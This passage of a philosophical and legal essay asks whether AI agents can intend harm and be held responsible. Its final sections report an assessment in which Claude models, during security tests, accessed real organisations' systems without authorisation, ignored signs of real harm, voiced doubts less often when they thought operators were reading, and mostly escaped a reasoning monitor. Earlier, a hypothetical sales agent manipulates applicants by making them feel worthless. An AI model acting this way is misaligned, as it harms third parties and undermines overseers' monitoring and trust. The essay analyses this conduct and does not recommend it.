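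An agent doesn't always pursue what it was rewarded for in training. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin it had been trained to collect. Similarly, if the cheese was always in the north corner during training, an agent rewarded for reaching it might later walk past a piece of cheese on its way to that corner. It would be acting competently but against its training reward. A language model might even do this knowingly, since it can represent what its developers rewarded and do something else. Sripada's first step holds for an agent like R-Max, which consults a stored table of rewards at every choice, but not for trained models in general.

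Sripada could repair the argument by replacing the reward function with whatever aims the model ended up with. A deployed model usually can't unlearn these aims, because its weights no longer change. But the repaired argument loses its original support. Sripada thought the reward function couldn't change because learning presupposes it, whereas the model acquired these aims by learning and could acquire others in the same way. The model might instead be excused because other people gave it its aims.

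Derk Pereboom has an argument about people in that position. In his first case, neuroscientists control a man's brain from moment to moment so that he decides to commit a murder. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to make the same decision. In the third, a strict upbringing had the same result, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could matter to responsibility, and concludes that the man is not responsible in any of them. Buckareff replies in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation prevents the man from exercising intentional agency at all. Such manipulation resembles the case in which Ann presses buttons to make Tom look at his watch.

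If Buckareff is right, a model isn't acting intentionally while a researcher is steering its activations. But ordinary training happens before the model acts, so it is more like early programming or a strict upbringing. People with strict upbringings often come to question what they learned, and the change lasts. A deployed model can question its instructions during a task, but its conclusion will affect later tasks only if it is saved in the model's notes or used in further training. This limit is a better reason to hesitate to blame the model than the origin of its aims.

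### Can a model own what it says?

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models are not responsible for anything, because responsibility requires commitment. A man who deliberately deceives someone has committed himself to a course of action, and we can ask him to justify it or take it back, whereas a man who knocks someone over during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment. Keshet thinks an agent can commit itself only if its states mean something to it and it can take its actions as its own.

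He argues that language models have neither. Because a model usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers. Nothing in the process endorses one answer or rejects the others, although the variation may look like choosing among alternatives.

Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, and Sripada and most compatibilists would agree. But the randomness can't be what disqualifies the model from being responsible, because developers can remove it by setting the program to take the most probable token every time, and nobody would think this changed whether the model was responsible. A draw at each word also doesn't rule out that something was settled earlier. When Claude wrote its couplet about the carrot, "rabbit" was shaping the line before the program had picked any of the line's words.

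Keshet also says that training involves no sampling. This is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but not when it later trains on its own answers. This later training still doesn't make the model committed to its answers, but it means the outcomes of its outputs have shaped it.

The argument therefore depends on ownership. Keshet's best example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justifies breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. Judging by what he says about people, to count as owning a commitment, a system would have to understand a future action as something it is committed to, recognise when it has failed, and either acknowledge the failure as its own or disown what it did. It would also have to weigh reasons as reasons, not just produce text that resembles weighing them.

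Researchers could test for much of this. Suppose an agent that keeps notes promises a user a report by Friday. On Thursday, another user offers it an easier job that would take all its time. If the promise matters to the agent, it should turn down the job or ask the first user to release it from the promise. If it misses the deadline, it should tell her without being asked and try to make up for the delay. It should also do these things when her request is worded differently or when it has a ready excuse. An agent that did so reliably would have commitments in a functional sense.

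Keshet would say that this is still not enough, because the agent's states might mean nothing to it. He would then be relying on Searle's view that handling symbols can't give them meaning, and no longer on a claim about sampling. Someone who thinks a state can get its meaning from its history and its connections to the world has no reason to accept Searle's view.

### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that something can be a moral agent without any of these inner states, an idea they called "mind-less morality". Véliz (2021) explains in *Moral zombies* that they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for a good or an evil if it is the source, and is also *responsible* only if it had the right intentional states. On this view, the coding agent is accountable for the lost files whatever its inner states. A tornado that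 wrecked the same disks presumably would not be accountable, because Floridi and Sanders mean agents that interact with their surroundings, operate independently and adapt.

Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so identifying something as a moral agent already identifies it as a proper target of praise or blame. This disagreement is partly about words. A term for the system that produced a harm is useful because engineers need to know which system to correct or switch off, and they can do that without settling whether it has a mind. But "accountable" is an unfortunate choice, because in ordinary English an accountable person owes other people an explanation, and the source of a harm may be unable to give one. The team that lost its files already knows which system deleted them, and Floridi and Sanders's notion of accountability doesn't help the team decide whether to resent that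 system.

### Must a moral agent be able to feel?

Véliz thinks only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can be a moral agent. She imagines *moral zombies*, which behave just as we do but feel nothing. Suppose you ask one to get off your foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts it moved for the reason you gave, since it has no idea what hurting is. She says for an AI that feels nothing, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their importance. A being that doesn't care about anything can't act for moral reasons, so it can't deserve praise or blame.

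She adds that locking up a robot that doesn't value freedom would only look like punishment, and that putting the blame on machines would let the people who built and used them avoid it. These may be good reasons not to put machines on trial, but neither shows that a machine can't be responsible. A man who no longer cared what happened to him could still be guilty, and blaming one party for a harm doesn't excuse another.

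Véliz also says that one cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. That fairly described most software in 2021. Language models now often change what they do when a user gives them a reason, so the dispute has moved to whether they respond to it *as* a reason.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies by listing four capacities that a moral agent needs, and argues that none of them requires consciousness:

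1. Acting intentionally. Toddlers can do this, but they aren't moral agents, because they lack the next capacity.
2. Having moral concepts, such as wrongness.
3. Responding to moral reasons. This means noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an action, and being ready to act differently because of it.
4. Understanding why things are right or wrong, which includes explaining this in one's own words and applying the explanation to new cases.

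The concept of pain is the hardest case for Semler. A being that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. Semler argues that this is enough to know one's obligations. After all, we understand that hurting an octopus is wrong, although we can't imagine being one.

Véliz answers that we need to have felt some pain, but not every kind. Everyone who worries about octopuses has been hurt at some time. Semler accepts that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that the argument is speculative to that extent. But Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that what it did was wrong, explains why, and offers to compensate the victim. It is hard to say why its inability to feel what the victim felt should excuse it completely.

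Semler is more convincing about wrongs such as breaking a promise or rigging a vote, where one can explain what is wrong without mentioning how anything feels. Cruelty is a harder case, because a being without feelings might know that pain matters only in the way that someone blind from birth knows that red is a striking colour. But a blind person can also know that drivers must stop at red lights, and a being without feelings might similarly know that it must not be cruel. A lack of feeling therefore seems more likely to reduce the blame for cruelty than to remove it.

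### Intending harm without being to blame

A toddler who wants her brother's toy may bite him to make him drop it. She intends to hurt him as a means of getting the toy, she could ask for it instead, and her wanting it makes the difference to what she does. By List's conditions she bites him of her own free will, but hardly anybody would blame her as they would an adult.

Machines could be in a similar position. Véliz describes programs that helped expensive, low-quality American colleges find customers by looking for people in poor areas who had clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Those programs only selected names. Suppose a language-model agent does the selling, and discovers that applicants sign more readily if it first makes them feel worthless. It plans messages to do this, checks whether they are working, and skips them if an applicant already feels worthless. By Ward and colleagues'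 definition, the agent intends the harm as a means. If asked in the abstract whether such messages are cruel, it explains very well why they are. But it never treats the cruelty as a reason not to send them, and would stop only if sales fell.

| Agent | Intends the harm | Has alternatives and control, as List defines them | Has moral concepts | Can respond to moral reasons | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
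| Toddler who bites | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sales agent | Yes | Plausibly | It can use the words | No | No |
| Zombie that harms on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Semler | Yes, according to Semler | Semler: yes. Véliz: no |
| Ordinary adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

We do blame human swindlers who are just as indifferent to their victims. The usual explanation is that a swindler can respond to moral reasons but fails to. He may be fair to his own children, for instance. Psychopaths are the disputed case, because they may lack this capacity altogether. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they are not full moral agents, while Semler thinks they may simply be bad ones. If a sales agent never responded to moral reasons in any setting, blaming it would be at least as doubtful as blaming a psychopath.

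A sales agent that sends cruel messages might act wrongly even if it doesn't deserve blame. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents whom we can also hold responsible. Semler argues that existing AI systems are neither, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. The first reason is open to doubt, given the evidence that some language models represent the world and that agents make and follow plans. The second is harder to dispute, but moral competence is a matter of degree and could change. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and explain why. If that training made the sales agent drop most of its cruel messages because they were cruel, it would have some capacity to respond to moral reasons, and the case for blaming it when it sent one anyway would be stronger.

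## How do people and the law attribute intentions to machines?

Most people who blame a machine haven't first asked whether it can respond to moral reasons. In experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, about 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming a robot, although philosophers had expected people to find this absurd. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested a possible explanation. They suspected that people see a robot pursuing a goal, credit it with knowledge and desires, and then blame it as they would blame a person with a guilty mind.

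### The robot and the fertiliser

The 513 participants, all in the United States, read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either a human employee, a company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either many people fell seriously ill after a dry season, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

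Participants' judgements of blame and wrongness depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Setting aside variation due to other factors, knowledge accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in blame, and the type of agent for only 4 per cent. For wrongness, the figures were 19 per cent and about 0.1 per cent. Participants credited all three types of agent with knowledge to roughly the same extent. On average, they leaned towards denying that any of them *wanted* to pollute the water, even when Jarvis knew it would happen.

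People might say that a robot "knows" something only as a figure of speech, as when someone says that a lift thinks it is on the third floor. Stuart and Kneer therefore asked participants to rate four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in inverted commas), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Participants didn't prefer the weaker wordings for the robot, and Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants literally meant that it knew. The study's design weakens this evidence, because the story had already said that the robot knew, so participants could agree just by reading carefully, and they could accept all four statements without choosing between them.

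Oddly, participants blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when rain prevented any harm, and they also tended to think it knew less. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people want to hold a human responsible, so they play down the robot's part. If so, the ratings partly reflect that desire, because the rain can't have changed what the robot knew when it spread the fertiliser.

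### When the AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story closer to today's agents, in which a user asks an AI to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. In the first of five experiments with British and American participants, 50 people rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 on average and the user's at 45. The average difference between the two ratings was 0.66 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants, which psychologists usually consider a medium to large effect.

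In the second experiment, when the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the ratings reversed, with 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. But an AI that came up with the goal as well as the means got practically the same blame as one that chose only the means. A third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person carried them out. The average blame for each part was:

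| Part in the story | Played by a human | Played by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack bank accounts | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks them on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to do it by hacking bank accounts | 94 | 74 |

Whatever the role, people blamed a human more than an AI. But they blamed an AI that decided to hack more than a human who had only asked for money, so they seem to have cared about who made the harmful decision.

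The fifth experiment is harder to explain that way. Here the AI consisted of a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the model that had planned the theft (70). If blame followed intention, the model should have received the most. The user also received less blame than in the version with an undivided AI (28 instead of 50), although the user had done exactly the same thing in both.

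Attitudes to chatbots are similarly mixed. In *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study of chatbots' apologies, participants on average credited chatbots with moderate agency, which included making plans and pursuing goals. Yet most described them in mechanical terms, and about 30 per cent called them machines that lack consciousness and are incapable of true understanding or moral responsibility.

These experiments are useful evidence about how jurors and customers may react. They also suggest that the ordinary concept of knowledge doesn't require a living body. But they can't show that any machine intends anything. Jarvis is a character in a story, with no inner states for anyone to examine. Most people could think that a real agent had acted on purpose and be wrong. Even on Dennett's view, whether an agent has intentions depends on how well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, not on how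 many people adopt that stance.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Courts often have to decide what a defendant had in mind, because the penalty depends on it. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal law, distinguishes four levels of fault. A farmer acts *purposely* if he spreads fertiliser in order to poison his neighbours' water, and *knowingly* if he spreads it only to grow more potatoes but is practically certain that it will poison the water. He is *reckless* if he is aware of a serious and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. He is *negligent* if he never thought of the risk but should have.

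The first three levels are hard to apply to a defendant without a mind, because they depend on what the defendant wanted or realised. Negligence is easier to apply, because it compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, but somebody still has to pay the damages or serve the sentence. According to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari asked in reply what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up.

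Courts convict companies of crimes even though companies, like machines, have no minds. But companies act through people. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act without any identifiable person in that role.

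### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can control it and foresee what it will do. If the machine keeps learning, perhaps nobody can do either. Suppose a farm robot discovers by trial and error that an untested chemical increases yields, and the chemical poisons a village. The programmer had never heard of the chemical, and the farm's owner had followed the manual. It seems unfair to blame them and absurd to blame the robot, so nobody is responsible for the poisoning.

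Alex Leveringhaus replies that the people who use such a machine are responsible for what it causes if they knowingly take the risk. This closes much of the gap, since anyone who puts a self-teaching robot in charge of chemicals knows that it may do something unexpected. But the owner is to blame only for risking the village's water, and we would blame a human manager more severely for deliberately poisoning it.

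Carro and Lagnado think their fourth experiment bears on the responsibility gap. They added the AI's developer to the story, and participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. This reduced the responsibility they attributed to the user, but hardly affected what they attributed to the AI. In the story, however, the developer had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which the gap is supposed to arise, where everybody has been careful.

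### Risky agents without intentions

If liability requires intent and programs have none, a firm might avoid liability by giving a job to a program. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose treating AI programs as agents that act on people's behalf and create risks, but have no intentions. Courts would judge the people and firms behind a program by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. A firm then couldn't lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

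A chatbot asked which crimes a politician has committed may invent several. Under American law, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot did either. They would ask whether its designers had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk, such as by testing it and filtering its output, much as a court might ask whether a car was badly designed. A user who publishes the invented accusations does have a state of mind, so the ordinary rules mostly apply to her.

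Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind partly to protect human freedom. If any honest mistake could ruin them, people would be afraid to criticise politicians. A program has no such fear, which is a good reason not to give it the same protection. But its designers can fear lawsuits and might respond by making chatbots useless for discussing politicians, which would be a loss to readers.

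Ayres and Balkin also say that, where necessary, courts should presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, which seems to conflict with the title of their proposal. They mean this presumption as a legal device, not a claim about how programs work. The law already treats a person who knows that a consequence is substantially certain as if he had desired it. But many consequences are foreseeable without being certain. When a medical program recommends chemotherapy, nausea is a foreseeable consequence, and presuming that the program intends it would treat a side effect as an aim.

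One could also look for the intent in the developers. *Manipulation and the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, discusses a suggestion by Ashton that draws on Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing that he is likely to hit King William II. The hunter aims at the deer but *obliquely* intends to hit the king. Developers might likewise obliquely intend whatever they know their system is likely to do. This works for a company that knows its chatbot will keep lonely users talking for hours, but not for one that didn't foresee what its system would do, which is when the responsibility gap arises.

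### Should courts ascribe intent to the system itself?

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. The people and firms behind it would still be liable. Gervais and Nay see legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, and point out that courts often ascribe it without finding out what anyone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably seemed serious.

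The best reason to attribute intent to a system is that some wrongs are hard to describe without it. Suppose a college's AI sales agent falsely tells applicants that the deadline is tonight. If the agent got this from an old date in its files, the college can correct the date. But if it says this because people sign faster under pressure, correcting the date won't help, and its conduct is much more like fraud. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article, proposes designing agents to obey the law, but an agent could hardly obey a law against deliberate deception unless there was some way to tell when its deception would be deliberate.

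However, some evidence supports Véliz's worry about shifting blame onto machines. Stuart and Kneer cite earlier research in which the more people blamed an AI, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. A firm would have an incentive to persuade a jury that its agent had acted on its own initiative. Proving what a system was aiming at could also be slow and expensive, whereas a victim only needs to show that the firm was careless.

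Ayres and Balkin therefore have the better rule for compensation. Ascribing intent to the system makes sense when how serious the wrong is, or which remedy is appropriate, depends on what the system was aiming at, as long as the firm still pays. But such a finding by a court wouldn't show that the system really intended anything, just as the court could enforce the sale of the farm even if its owner had been joking.

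### A verdict of recklessness

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which ascribes mental states to the company's models. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

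In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now found *biased reasoning*, because the models discounted evidence that they were on the real internet, and *recklessness*, because they were willing to cause harm to pursue their task. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

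In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 plainly aimed to complete its exercise, since it worked on nothing else for hours. It is less clear whether it believed it was in a simulation. In its written reasoning, it treated the results of 72 per cent of its actions as part of a simulation, and clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1 per cent. When researchers showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but didn't do so during the task.

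Legal recklessness also requires awareness of a risk. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might, but later the figure fell almost to zero for a long stretch.

The best support for the charge that the model *disregarded* the risk comes from replays in which the researchers edited the evidence. They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added signs that its target was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. Only an outright statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon that route. A person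 who goes ahead despite good reason to expect harm, and stops only when certain of it, is reckless.

Another experiment suggests a less damning explanation. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since. The model may have continued largely because it had already started, which would be more like losing sight of a risk than accepting one.

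Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69 to 23 per cent. Anthropic calls this reckless too, but in legal terms it looks more like negligence, because the model had hardly considered whether it had permission. When the researchers asked who had given permission, the model conceded that nobody had.

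The record of what the models did is good evidence that they weren't trying to hide their actions, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 was candid about its doubts. The model admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers told it that the operators wouldn't read them, and in 13 per cent otherwise. A tool that translates a model's activations into words also suggested unspoken doubts, but the tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak.

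Someone who denies that language models have mental states could read the verdict as shorthand:

| Mental state | What the words would be shorthand for |
|---|---|
| It believed that it was in a simulation | It usually wrote that it was |
| Its reasoning was biased | It classified the same evidence differently during the task |
| It was reckless | Signs of real harm, short of certainty, didn't change what it did |
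| It didn't mean to conceal anything | The record contains no attempt to hide its actions |

Much of the assessment would still hold after this translation. The July account implied that the model would stop if it had good evidence that its targets were real, but in the replays Mythos 5 often didn't stop. That correction is factual, however one reads "believed". It also has practical consequences, because an automated monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1 per cent of its actions, compared with about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning.

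The translation would remove any criticism of the model itself. Recklessness is a fault in someone who can see a risk and ought to care about it, but a mere tendency to carry on is a defect, like bad brakes. Anthropic's suspicion that the model's confidence was "perhaps not genuine" would also mean only that the model's words didn't fit the rest of its behaviour. A functionalist might say that this is all an insincere belief is. If changing what the model says about its situation hardly changes what it does, the belief it professes isn't the one guiding it. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

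Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, a court could set that disagreement aside and ask whether Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had taken reasonable care. It would consider the misconfigured connection and the milder forms of the same behaviour that Anthropic had seen in earlier models. It would also consider Anthropic's decision to leave some exercises in respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now thinks this decision was a mistake based on imperfect information. Whether it was negligent would depend on what a reasonable developer would have known at the time.
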